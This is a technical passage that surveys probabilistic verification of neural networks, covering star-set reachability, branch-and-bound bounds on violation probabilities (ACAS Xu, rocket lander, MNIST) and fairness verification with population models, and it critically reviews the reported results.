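For example, if S1 means α1 ≥ 3 and S2 means α2 ≥ 3 in the running example's box, each has probability 0.1318%. Both happen with probability 0.0002%, so at least one happens with probability 0.2635%. With n overlapping alternatives, the full formula can have 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which is over a million for n = 20. The largest individual probability is a quick lower bound, and the sum of the individual probabilities is an upper bound.

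Tran applies the logic to adaptive cruise control, where a network adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. The safe distance is 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. The formula describes a lasting violation, in which the distance is at or below the safe distance at some step up to T and remains so for the next five steps.

| Last permitted starting step T | Probability of a lasting violation |
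|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 1.902% to 1.907% |
| 30 | 1.21% to 1.25% |

The last row cannot be right if the other settings were the same. Any trajectory with a lasting violation that starts by step 20 also has one that starts by step 30, so the probability cannot fall as T increases. At least one of the two ranges must be wrong, even though each is less than 0.05 percentage points wide.

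The *StarV* paper tests a different requirement on a cruise controller and compares the results with those of an earlier method, NeuroSymbolic. ProbStar Temporal Logic gave a satisfaction probability of 0.9512 for 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The 50-step analysis took 29 seconds, compared with 357 seconds for NeuroSymbolic, which calculates the margin by which the requirement holds. All of NeuroSymbolic's margins were positive, so the requirement holds from every starting state in the set. Therefore 0.9512 is most likely the probability of the starting set, not rescaled to 1, and doesn't mean that the controller fails about 5% of the time.

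StarV can compute probabilities only for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, and for linear physical systems. It can't compute them for sigmoid networks, because a sigmoid unit has no linear pieces to split along, but it can still analyse these networks by computing a set that contains their outputs.

### What "exact" means

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, which developed the underlying method, uses "exact" to mean sound and complete. The output stars contain every output the network can produce from the input set and nothing else. ProbStars are also exact in this sense, apart from rounding.

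The drawback is the number of stars. The 100 hidden units of a rocket lander network allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 10³⁰. Most of them cannot occur when there are few inputs. With two inputs, a first layer of 32 units has over 4 billion conceivable patterns, but at most 529 can occur, because 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. With nine inputs, the limit is about 43 million, and each further layer can split every piece again. This helps explain why the benchmarks have so few inputs. An exact analysis of image noise, with hundreds of independent pixels, would be far harder.

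Tran and colleagues say that the exact algorithm computes "the precise probability of safety violation", but Goubault and Putot object that the sets are exact but the probabilities are partly estimated. To show this, they reran the analysis of ACAS Xu property 2 on network 1-6 with different numbers of processor cores.

| Run | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Original experiment (2023) | 18.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
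| Goubault and Putot, 8 cores | 15.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Goubault and Putot, 4 cores | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Goubault and Putot, 1 core | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *StarV* (2025), 16 cores | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *StarV* (2025), 10 million random samples | 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The number of cores should not affect an exact result. The last row suggests a more serious problem. If its samples came from the same input distribution, all five "exact" values are several times too high. The row corresponds to 4 violations in 10 million samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, whereas a true probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ would produce about 90.

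The *StarV* table reports 80,621 violating stars for this network. Their average probability is about 10⁻¹⁰, so an upward error of that size in each would explain most of the total. A consistent bias would add up across the stars, whereas independent errors in both directions would largely cancel. The published results do not show which part of the calculation is responsible.

The paper argues that sampling needs many samples, and possibly too much memory, when violations are rare. In this case, though, sampling took 223 seconds, about a sixth as long as the exact analysis. Memory need not be a problem, because a program can process the samples in batches.

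Some of the bounds are wrong too. For property 3 on network 1-7, where every input in the box is a violation, the correct unrescaled value is 0.986574. In the 2023 experiment, the value reported as exact was 0.976871, and the approximate algorithm gave bounds of 0.9801 and 0.9804. In 2025 the exact algorithm gave the correct value, but the approximate one gave an upper bound of 0.985307, which is still below it. The formula L + D is sound only if L and D are accurate, and here both are sums of numerical estimates.

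An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the violation probability is 98%, but an error of a factor of ten or more could change whether a system is found to meet a limit of one in a million. A guaranteed result requires proven lower and upper bounds on the probability of each polytope. Goubault and Putot's method avoids numerical integration and gives guaranteed bounds, but for property 2 on network 1-6 they range from 0 to 2%. Covering the polytopes with boxes would also give guaranteed bounds, but 80,621 polytopes in five dimensions could require an enormous number of boxes.

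## Bounding the probability by branch-and-bound

Probabilistic stars describe the violation set exactly but can only estimate the probabilities of its slanted pieces. The probability of a box is easy to compute when the inputs are independent, but no finite number of boxes exactly fills a region with a slanted edge. Branch-and-bound therefore computes lower and upper bounds on the violation probability. It divides the inputs into parts and tries to prove, for each part, that the property holds everywhere in it or fails everywhere in it. If it can prove neither, the part is undecided and can be split again. As in the earlier example with boxes, the total probability of the violating parts is a lower bound, and one minus the total probability of the safe parts is an upper bound. The two bounds differ by the total probability of the undecided parts.

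Ordinary verifiers also use branch-and-bound, but to prove a property they have to check every part of the input set, however improbable. A probabilistic verifier can ignore the remaining parts once their total probability is small enough.

### Nine boxes in the running example

Cutting each axis of the running example at 0 and 0.75 divides the square into nine boxes. The cuts at 0 fix the sign of both preactivations in every box, so the linear bounds are exact and the verdict for each box follows from the values of f at its corners.

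| Boxes | Range of f | Verdict | Gaussian centred at (0, 0) | Gaussian centred at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs below 0.75 (four boxes) | 0 to 1.5 | safe | 87.1% | 10.0% |
| Both inputs above 0.75 (one box) | −2.5 to 0 | violating | 0.4% | 46.8% |
| One input below 0, the other above 0.75 (two boxes) | −0.5 to 0.75 | undecided | 3.3% each | 1.6% each |
| One input between 0 and 0.75, the other above 0.75 (two boxes) | −1.25 to 0.75 | undecided | 2.9% each | 20.0% each |

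(At the corner (0.75, 0.75), f is exactly zero, but a single point has no probability.)

Under the Gaussian centred at (0, 0) with standard deviation 0.5, the nine boxes bound the violation probability between 0.4% and 12.9%. Under the one centred at (1, 1), the same boxes bound it between 46.8% and 90.0%.

The input distribution also determines which box to split next. Settling a box completely narrows the gap by the probability of that box, so it makes sense to start with the most probable one. With the Gaussian centred at (0, 0), this is a box with one input below 0, such as the one where x1 is between −2 and 0 and x2 is between 0.75 and 2. With the Gaussian centred at (1, 1), those boxes have little probability, and the algorithm should start with a box where one input is between 0 and 0.75.

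In the first case, we can split x2 at its midpoint, 1.375. The lower half is safe because f is at least 0.125 there. It holds 3.2% of the probability, so the upper bound falls from 12.9% to 9.7%. The upper half stays undecided but holds only 0.15%. Splitting the mirror-image box the same way lowers the upper bound to 6.5%.

The next most probable box has x1 between 0 and 0.75 and x2 between 0.75 and 2. The boundary x1 + x2 = 1.5 runs through it, and splitting the box at the midpoint of either x1 or x2 leaves both halves undecided. The bounds therefore don't change until the algorithm splits these halves again.

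### Splitting the input space

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the conference version of their 2024 preprint, report that their algorithm cuts solving times on several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. The core of the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Select the N undecided boxes with the highest probability, so that a processor can handle them in parallel.
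2. Compute lower and upper bounds on the network's output in each box, with CROWN or a similar tool.
3. Remove the boxes that these bounds prove safe or violating.
4. Add the probabilities of the removed boxes to the running totals and report the new bounds.
5. Split each remaining box of the batch along one input.

The algorithm stops when the bounds are sufficient to answer the question, for instance when the upper bound is below a permitted violation probability. It can also bound several probabilities at once and combine the bounds, which fairness properties require.

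Inputs can also be discrete. When the algorithm splits the range of an integer input, such as a person's age, it rounds the two new limits so that each integer falls in exactly one part. For a categorical input, it separates one value from all the others.

Choosing which input to split matters a great deal. The simplest rule is to split the longest side. In our example, the box has length 2 along x1 and 1.25 along x2, so this rule would split x1. That would be useless, because the first unit is off throughout the box and f depends only on x2.

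Boetius and colleagues get their best results from a rule called BaBSB, which evaluates each possible split with fast interval arithmetic. A split's score is either the higher of the two halves' lower bounds or the negative of the lower of their upper bounds, whichever is larger. If the score is positive, interval arithmetic already settles at least one half. In our box, splitting x1 leaves the range of f at −0.5 to 0.75 in both halves, so the score is −0.5. Splitting x2 gives one half a lower bound of 0.125 and scores 0.125, so BaBSB splits x2.

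### Soundness and completeness of input splitting

The soundness proof assumes that the tool's output bounds are valid. Every box the algorithm removes as violating then lies inside the violation set. The boxes don't overlap, so their total probability is a lower bound on the violation probability. The same argument for the safe boxes gives the upper bound. Both bounds hold after every round, so a user can stop the algorithm at any time. Boetius and colleagues don't account for floating-point errors in the sums, although they say the method could be extended to do so.

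Completeness requires the gap to shrink towards zero, and the proof needs three conditions:

- The bounds on the output must close in on the true value as a box shrinks to a point. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both meet this condition.
- The splitting rule must eventually shorten every side of a box.
- Every undecided box with positive probability must eventually get its turn. Selecting the most probable boxes ensures this, because repeated splitting makes the pieces of the other boxes less and less probable.

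Any input where f is not zero then eventually falls in a box small enough that the output bounds lie entirely on one side of zero. Only inputs on the boundary f = 0 can stay undecided forever, so the proof must also assume that the boundary has probability zero.

BaBSB doesn't meet the second condition, since nothing prevents it from neglecting an input forever. The completeness theorem therefore doesn't cover the version that Boetius and colleagues used in their experiments, though this doesn't affect soundness. The theorem covers a variant that splits the longest side at regular intervals and uses BaBSB the rest of the time, and they report that this variant performs about as well.

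### Run times on ACAS Xu

Boetius and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. One experiment measured the violation rate for ACAS Xu property 2, the "clear of conflict" requirement, under uniformly distributed inputs. They compared their bounds with the results of two tools from Marzari's group: ProVe_SLR, which computes the rate exactly, and ε-ProVe, which uses samples to find an upper bound with 99.9% confidence.

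| Network | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate (time) | ε-ProVe upper bound (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4-9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

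On networks 4-3 and 5-8, branch-and-bound found a tighter upper bound in ten seconds than ε-ProVe found in about a minute, and its bound has no chance of sampling error. ε-ProVe did better on network 4-9, where violations are rare. Branch-and-bound was both faster and tighter on 13 of the 36 networks tested. This is surprisingly competitive for a method with an absolute guarantee, but not enough to replace sampling in general.

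The bounds improve quickly at first and then slowly, because more boxes are needed as the undecided probability shrinks. Suppose the boundary of the violation set is slanted and the boxes along it have sides of length h. With n inputs, the boundary crosses roughly 1/hⁿ⁻¹ boxes, and their total volume is proportional to h. Halving the undecided probability therefore takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes, which is a factor of 2 with two inputs, 16 with five and 256 with nine.

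The table fits this estimate fairly well. With five inputs, 60 times as much computing should shrink the gap by a factor of about 2.8, the fourth root of 60. Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 for networks 4-3 and 5-8, but by a factor of 7 for network 4-9, so the estimate can be too pessimistic.

The noise study mentioned earlier, in which branch-and-bound averaged 21 seconds per problem and SpaceScanner 33 minutes, was an easier test. The noise affected only two of the five inputs, by up to 5% of their range, so the problems were effectively two-dimensional. Branch-and-bound solved half of them in about 6 seconds or less, and the slowest took 209 seconds. The comparison is inexact because the original test inputs were not available and Boetius and colleagues drew new ones at random. But SpaceScanner ran on faster hardware, and the choice of test inputs is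 unlikely to explain an almost hundredfold difference.

On a set of fairness problems with one to eight inputs, the algorithm solved all but the largest within an hour.

### Splitting on the signs of preactivations

The best ordinary verifiers for large networks split on units instead of inputs, considering separately the cases where an unstable unit is on and where it is off. Boetius and colleagues call this a promising direction for probabilistic verification but note that the resulting parts are not boxes, so their probabilities are slow to compute.

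Wang and Tsiotras took this approach in September 2025 with BaB-prob. A branch in their algorithm is a list of units whose signs are fixed, and its probability is

P(f(X) > 0 and every listed unit has its listed sign).

Preactivations in deeper layers are not linear in the input, so the algorithm bounds them with linear functions, as it does f. It gets a lower bound on the branch probability by requiring the lower bound on f to be positive, the lower bound on each "on" unit to be at least zero, and the upper bound on each "off" unit to be negative. Swapping lower and upper bounds in these conditions gives an upper bound on the branch probability. In both cases, the inputs that meet the conditions form a polytope. Summing the lower and upper bounds separately over all branches gives the bounds for the whole problem.

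With no units fixed, this calculation is the same as PROVEN's, so BaB-prob starts with PROVEN's bounds. It then repeatedly takes the branch with the widest gap between its upper and lower probability bounds, splits it on one unstable unit, and recomputes the linear bounds for both new branches.

In the running example under the Gaussian centred at (0, 0), this works very well.

| Number of splits | Signs fixed | Bounds on the violation probability |
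|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.7% to 92.1% |
| 1 | unit 1 | 1.7% to 19.5% |
| 2 | unit 1, and unit 2 where unit 1 is on | 1.8% to 2.9% |
| 3 | both units everywhere | 1.8% |

After three splits, the branches are the four activation patterns, and the lower and upper bounds are equal. Splitting the input into boxes could never make them equal, because part of the boundary is slanted. But the last row requires the Gaussian probability of a slanted polytope, so BaB-prob has the same numerical problem as probabilistic stars.

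The completeness proof relies on a network having finitely many units. If the algorithm hasn't stopped earlier, it eventually fixes every unstable unit. Nothing is then left to approximate, so the lower and upper bounds coincide. In theory, the algorithm can therefore handle a violation probability that exactly equals the permitted limit, which input splitting can't. In practice, no numerical integration is accurate enough to settle that case.

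### The uncertainty level and two splitting rules

Splitting on a unit in a deep layer can be ineffective, because the algorithm only bounds the unit's preactivation between two linear functions of the input. At inputs where the lower function is negative and the upper one is positive, they don't determine the unit's sign. After the split, these inputs can count towards the upper bounds on the probability for both new branches, but not towards either lower bound.

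Wang and Tsiotras define the uncertainty level of a unit as the probability that this happens:

P(upper linear bound ≥ 0 and lower linear bound < 0).

Suppose the running example had another layer that applied a ReLU to f. Before any splits, the linear bounds on f are −0.5 − x1/2 − x2/2 and 1.5 − x1 − x2. They have opposite signs when x1 + x2 is between −1 and 1.5, which happens with a probability of about 90%. Splitting on the new unit first would therefore achieve little. Once the signs of the two first-layer units are fixed, both linear bounds equal f and the uncertainty level is zero.

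The BaB-prob-ordered rule follows directly from this. It splits on all unstable units in the first layer before it moves to the second, and so on, so the uncertainty level of the chosen unit is always zero. However, a unit with a low uncertainty level may have little influence on the output. A convolutional network can have tens of thousands of units in a layer, and the rule may spend all its time on such units.

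The other rule, BaB+BaBSR-prob, deals with this by ranking the unstable units with BaBSR, a score from ordinary verification that estimates how much a split would improve the lower bound on f. It then picks the first unit in the ranking whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. This rule needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than the ordered rule on convolutional networks, but generally needed more on fully connected networks.

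### Tests against PROVEN and input splitting

Wang and Tsiotras compared both versions with PROVEN, which they had to reimplement because its code is not public, and with the input-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues. The image problems are the noise tests described earlier, with 30 images per network, one randomly chosen rival class and a required probability of 95%. Each problem had a limit of 120 seconds. The remaining problems come from the 2025 verification competition. The table shows the share of problems each method solved.

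| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 784 | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| Competition, safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
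| Competition, ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Competition, linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| Competition, cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

On the six-layer MNIST network, input splitting solved 7 of the 30 problems and took 92.01 seconds on average. The 23 failures, at 120 seconds each, contribute 92.00 seconds to that average, so it must have solved the other seven almost instantly. Splitting evidently didn't help with any image that wasn't easy from the start.

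This is expected with 784 inputs. Halving one pixel's range barely changes the linear bounds, because the other 783 pixels still vary as much as before, and halving every pixel's range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Splitting on a unit removes the approximation at that unit, however many inputs there are. The noise in these tests was also small, so probably only a limited number of units were unstable.

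With five inputs, splitting the inputs has the advantage instead. Halving every input's range gives only 32 boxes, and each cut narrows the ranges of many units at once. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, and the competition's input regions are large enough to make many of them unstable. The exact ProbStar analysis of one such network found 376,352 activation patterns, and BaB-prob may have to work through a large share of them, fixing one unit at a time.

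The number of inputs doesn't explain everything, though. The cersyve problems have at most five inputs, but BaB-prob solved all of them and input splitting didn't solve them all. The number of unstable units presumably matters too. Wang and Tsiotras also let input splitting process only four or eight boxes at a time in these tests, although its design relies on large batches. Larger batches might have raised its score on the small networks, but they wouldn't have been enough on images.

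PROVEN took less than a fifth of a second per problem on average, so it is still worth running first. On the two-layer CIFAR-10 network with 256 units per layer, it solved 97% of the problems alone.

### What sampling does to the guarantee

BaB-prob's proofs of soundness and completeness assume exact branch probabilities, but in the experiments Wang and Tsiotras estimated each one from 100,000 random inputs. If the estimated bound passes the threshold by a margin d, they use Bernstein's inequality to put the statistical confidence of the verdict at

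1 − exp(−N d² / (2V + 2d/3)) or more,

where N is 100,000 and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all branch probabilities p.

Every split tightens the exact bounds but makes the estimates noisier. Each branch has its own sample and its own error, so V grows as the algorithm splits. With a single branch of probability 0.95, V is 0.0475, and a margin of 0.3 percentage points is enough for 99.99% confidence. If the same probability is spread over thousands of small branches, V approaches 0.95 and the required margin is 1.3 percentage points.

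The reported confidence exceeds 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems, but this is somewhat optimistic. The formula requires the true branch probabilities, but Wang and Tsiotras use estimates. It also covers only a single check, but the algorithm checks after every split and stops when the result is good enough. With a thousand checks at 99.99% confidence each, the guaranteed overall confidence is only about 90%. The actual risk of error is probably much smaller, because successive checks share most of their samples.

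A more basic objection is that plain sampling gives the same kind of guarantee with much less computation. If the fraction of 46,000 noisy images that satisfy the property is one percentage point above the threshold, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.99% confidence that the true probability exceeds the threshold. BaB-prob uses more draws than that for one branch. The experiments usefully show how few splits the algorithm needs, but for these problems sampling is enough for anyone who accepts a statistical guarantee. Branch-and-bound would have an advantage over sampling if there were a reliable way to bound the probabilities of polytopes with hundreds of inputs.

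In a separate check on 60 tiny random networks, input splitting and both versions of BaB-prob agreed with a large sampling test every time. PROVEN reached a verdict on 9, all correct.

### Boxes from regression trees

Li and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, August 2026) return to splitting the inputs but choose the cuts differently. Cutting a box in the middle doesn't take into account where the boundary is. In the running example, where x1 is negative and x2 is between 0.75 and 2, the boundary is at x2 = 1.5. Repeated halving never cuts exactly there, so it takes many steps to close in on the boundary. One cut just below 1.5 and another just above it would leave only a thin strip undecided.

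To find such cuts, the method takes the most probable undecided box and runs the network on random inputs from it. Depending on the settings, these inputs come from the input distribution, a uniform distribution, or both. If the sample contains both safe and violating inputs, the method draws more and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the boundary.

It then fits a regression tree to the sample. A regression tree predicts a number through a series of tests such as "is x2 below 1.49?", each of which divides a box in two. The fitting procedure chooses tests that make the outputs within each part as similar as possible, with a penalty for cutting sides that are already short. The method passes the final boxes, which Li and colleagues call probabilistic hulls, to CROWN for a proof, so a misleading sample can't make a bound wrong.

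In Li and colleagues' method, the sampling needs only black-box access to the network, but CROWN uses the weights. The method as a whole is therefore not black-box, although they say it is. It works with many activation functions, including tanh, for which ProbStars can't compute probabilities.

### Results on ACAS Xu and the rocket lander

The algorithm as described stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen limit. In the experiments, Li and colleagues used a weaker rule, stopping when no single undecided box had a probability above the limit, which was 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu. The probabilities of thousands of small boxes can add up, so the final gap was sometimes several percentage points. For network 3-7 it was 7.6 points, so at least 7,600 boxes were still undecided.

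The table shows bounds on the violation probability for ACAS Xu property 2 with Gaussian inputs. ProbStar dropped stars with a probability below 10⁻⁵.

| Network | Regression trees | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0% to 1.5% | 47 s | 0.28% to 6.6% | 316 s |
| 2-9 | 0.006% to 4.6% | 249 s | 0.03% to 12.0% | 747 s |
| 3-1 | 2.8% to 7.7% | 190 s | 3.1% to 8.6% | 274 s |
| 3-6 | 1.8% to 8.5% | 360 s | 2.1% to 12.0% | 577 s |

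On all nine networks tested, the regression-tree method was faster than ProbStar and gave a narrower range. The range was narrower almost entirely because the upper bounds were lower. ProbStar's lower bounds were usually a little higher, but they use estimated probabilities, whereas the regression-tree method's box probabilities are exact up to rounding.

Part of the difference comes from how the two methods treat improbable inputs. ProbStar's upper bounds here are about 1.3 percentage points higher than in its original experiment, which matches the 1.34% of the Gaussian that lies outside the box it analyses. Without this increase, its range for network 3-1 would be slightly narrower than the range from regression trees.

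Some of the comparison figures also look unreliable. ProbStar's lower bound of 0.28% for network 1-6 is probably a copying error, since the original experiment gave 0.0003% and its lower bounds for the other three networks in the table match the new ones. ProbStar's reported runtime without parallel computing is 8.996 times its parallel runtime on all nine networks, which suggests that someone calculated one set of runtimes from the other.

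Li and colleagues also report that "basic branch-and-bound", which they attribute to Boetius and colleagues, failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. But their version always cuts the longest side in half and doesn't use BaBSB. The table also gives no bounds for it, although branch-and-bound has valid bounds whenever it stops. In Boetius and colleagues' own tests on this property, the gap between the bounds was below 0.7 points after an hour, though on different networks and with uniform inputs. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how the full method performs.

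A better test of the regression trees used ACAS Xu networks retrained with tanh units and gave each method half an hour. This time Li and colleagues recorded the bounds of basic branch-and-bound. On network 3-6, it still had a gap of 22.6 points after half an hour, while regression trees reached 6.8 points in 20 minutes. On network 3-1, the final gaps were similar, but regression trees took 68 seconds instead of 1,413. On both networks, choosing the cuts from samples worked better than always halving the longest side. Nobody has yet published a comparison of regression trees with BaBSB.

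The results are much weaker for the rocket lander networks, which have nine inputs. Both methods ignored parts with a probability below 10⁻³, a hundred times the limit for ACAS Xu.

| Network and property | Gap, regression trees | Time | Gap, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0, property 1 | 65 points | 172 s | 72 points | 418 s |
| Network 0, property 2 | 26 points | 85 s | 83 points | 598 s |
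| Network 1, property 1 | 23 points | 71 s | 55 points | 438 s |
| Network 1, property 2 | 8 points | 23 s | 36 points | 320 s |

Regression trees do better in every comparison, but bounds 65 points apart give almost no information about the probability. ProbStar's original experiment had already bounded the same probability to within 6.7 points in 1,159 seconds with the lower threshold.

Li and colleagues tuned their settings by trying many combinations on one ACAS Xu network and one rocket lander network, both of which also appear in their results. They acknowledge that the number of boxes in their method still grows rapidly with the number of inputs. A box that the boundary barely touches is especially troublesome, because separating one small corner from the rest can take many cuts.

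## Fairness as a comparison of probabilities

Some requirements compare two probabilities instead of limiting one. Suppose a bank or an employer uses a neural network to decide about people, some of whom belong to a historically disadvantaged group. Group fairness asks whether the network accepts people from that group about as often as it accepts others. A common version, demographic parity, requires

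P(accepted | disadvantaged group) / P(accepted | advantaged group) ≥ γ,

where Boetius and colleagues give γ = 0.8 as a common choice.

This requirement has no meaning without an input distribution. The network cannot violate it on a single applicant, because rejecting one person is compatible with almost any pair of acceptance rates.

Suppose the network in the running example accepts an applicant when f > 0, and that inputs follow the Gaussian centred at (0, 0) for the advantaged group and the one centred at (1, 1) for the disadvantaged group. The acceptance probabilities are then 98.2% and 25%, a ratio of about 0.25, so the network fails badly even though it never receives the applicant's group as an input.

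### Groups and individuals

Individual fairness requires similar people to get the same decision. In its simplest form, two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex, must get the same decision. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) describes this as worst-case fairness and group fairness as average-case. A single such pair with different decisions is a counterexample, so ordinary verification can check the property without an input distribution. The Fairify tool encodes two copies of the network and searches for such a pair with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic.

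Neither kind of fairness implies the other. Suppose a network accepts women whose first input is positive and men whose first input is negative, and both signs are equally likely in each group. It accepts half of each group, so its parity ratio is 1, yet changing anyone's sex would change the decision. Conversely, Boetius and colleagues point out that a network trivially satisfies this form of individual fairness if it never receives the protected attribute. The network in the running example satisfies it this way, but its parity ratio is 0.25.

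Biswas and Rajan also consider a stricter version in which the two people may differ slightly in other attributes, for instance by five years of age. If the attributes are continuous, a network can satisfy this version over its whole input domain only by giving everyone the same decision. Any other network has a boundary between acceptance and rejection, and close to it there are always two nearly identical people from different groups who get different decisions.

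Albarghouthi and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the probability that two similar people get different decisions. Their version needs a distribution over pairs of people.

### Population models and boxes

A population model is a probability distribution over the people on whom a decision program is used. Albarghouthi and colleagues write it as a probabilistic program, which is an ordinary program that can also draw random numbers. The model in their case study draws three numbers for each job applicant:

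- ethnicity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10
- the rank of the applicant's college, with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 (a lower rank is better)
- years of experience, with mean 10 and standard deviation 5

All three are Gaussian. Applicants with an ethnicity value above 10 form the protected group, about 16% of the population, and the model adds 5 to their college rank.

The decision program hires anyone whose college rank is at most 5, and anyone whose experience minus college rank is above −5. It is a small decision tree, but apart from ties it makes the same decisions as a network with a single ReLU,

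h(rank, experience) = 5 − rank + ReLU(experience),

which hires the applicant when h > 0.

The verifier finds the hiring probabilities by combining the population model with the decision program. The three random draws determine everything that happens in a run, so the outcome "protected and hired" corresponds to a set of points in three dimensions. Linear inequalities describe this set, and its probability is a weighted volume. Working with the draws is easier than working with the applicants' attributes because the draws are independent, while ethnicity and college rank are correlated in this population. The probability of a box is therefore a product of one-dimensional probabilities.

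The verifier uses an SMT solver to find a box that lies entirely inside the set, records its probability, and then looks for another box that doesn't overlap with it. As in the earlier box examples, the sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the set's probability, and the same procedure on the complement of the set gives an upper bound.

For applicants outside the protected group, one suitable box contains the 5.6% with a college rank below 10 and more than 5 years of experience. A second box (ranks 10 to 15, more than 10 years) and a third (ranks 15 to 20, more than 15 years) raise the lower bound to 12.6%. The true hiring probability is 18.6%. In the protected group it is 9.0%, so the ratio is 0.48 and the network fails at γ = 0.8.

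The boxes also serve as a certificate. An outside party can recompute their probabilities and check that the boxes lie where the verifier reported, without repeating the search.

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents the verification tool that grew out of this work. To find boxes with a high probability, FairSquare approximates each density with a step function, because the solver can handle the area under a step function as a linear formula. The team used it to prove or disprove group fairness for decision trees, linear classifiers and small ReLU networks trained on real datasets.

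### Bounds on a ratio

Bounds on two acceptance probabilities also bound their ratio. The smallest possible ratio is the lower bound for the disadvantaged group divided by the upper bound for the advantaged group, and the largest is the reverse. Suppose the acceptance probability is between 0.25 and 0.30 in the disadvantaged group and between 0.317 and 0.35 in the advantaged group. The ratio is then between

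0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71 and 0.30/0.317 ≈ 0.95,

which leaves a threshold of 0.8 undecided. More boxes could settle it either way. If the bounds narrow to 0.28–0.29 and 0.33–0.34, the ratio is at least 0.82 and the network passes. If the first range narrows to 0.25–0.26 instead, the ratio is at most 0.79 and it fails.

Coarse bounds are enough when the ratio is far from the threshold. Cutting the running example's square into nine boxes showed that the acceptance probability is between 87.1% and 99.6% for the Gaussian centred at (0, 0) and between 10.0% and 53.2% for the one centred at (1, 1). The ratio is therefore between 0.10 and 0.61, which proves that the network fails.

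Ratios are harder to bound when acceptance is rare. If both probabilities are between 2% and 3%, the ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.5. Small groups cause a similar difficulty, because a group's acceptance rate is the probability of being in the group and accepted, divided by the probability of being in the group. In the hiring example, undecided boxes that hold 1% of the population could change the protected group's hiring rate by 6.3 percentage points.

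Boetius and colleagues apply branch-and-bound to this problem. For each group, they bound the probability that a person belongs to it and the probability that a person both belongs to it and is accepted. Interval arithmetic combines these four pairs of bounds into bounds on the ratio, which the algorithm tightens until they show whether the network is fair. The algorithm uses linear bounds on the network's output where FairSquare calls an SMT solver.

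The comparison of branch-and-bound with FairSquare used 18 problems from the FairSquare experiments, which combine three networks, two fairness requirements and three population models. The networks make predictions from a standard set of census records called Adult. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, branch-and-bound solved four more problems than FairSquare. On the problems that both tools solved, branch-and-bound had a median time of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare, and its slowest run took 17 seconds, compared with 657.

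These are tiny problems, with two or three inputs and a single hidden layer of one or two units. FairSquare's failures on some of them suggest that it cannot handle networks of practical size. The harder fairness problems mentioned earlier come from MiniACSIncome, which Boetius and colleagues built from more recent census data. Its networks have up to 10,000 hidden units in one layer. Branch-and-bound solved all but one of these problems within an hour.

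### Sampling and learned Markov chains

Sampling can also compare acceptance rates, with a statistical guarantee. If the acceptance rates in random samples from two groups are 28% and 33%, about 34,000 people from each group are needed to confirm with 99% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality, that the ratio of the true rates is at least 0.8.

VeriFair, which Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama published in 2019, takes this approach with adaptive concentration inequalities. These hold for every sample size simultaneously, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. VeriFair can therefore keep drawing people from the population model and stop as soon as the bounds on the ratio both lie on the same side of the threshold.

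*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) organises the samples into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to another. A typical path goes from a starting state to the person's group and then to the network's decision. The method estimates each probability from how often the step occurs in the samples.

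Their fairness criterion limits the difference between acceptance rates, usually to 10 percentage points, instead of the ratio. The two criteria can give different results. The hiring network accepts 18.6% of one group and 9.0% of the other, a difference of 9.6 points, so it passes with a limit of 10 points but fails with a minimum ratio of 0.8.

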